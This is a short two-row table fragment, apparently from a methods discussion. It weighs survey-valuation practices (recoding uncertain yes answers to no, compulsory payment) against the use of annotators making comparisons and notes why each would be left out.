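| Changing an uncertain yes to no | Depends on a cutoff that only real payments can check | Leave out, because a comparison has no equivalent of no |
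| Compulsory payment | Gives voters a reason to answer truthfully | Leave out, because annotators buy nothing |
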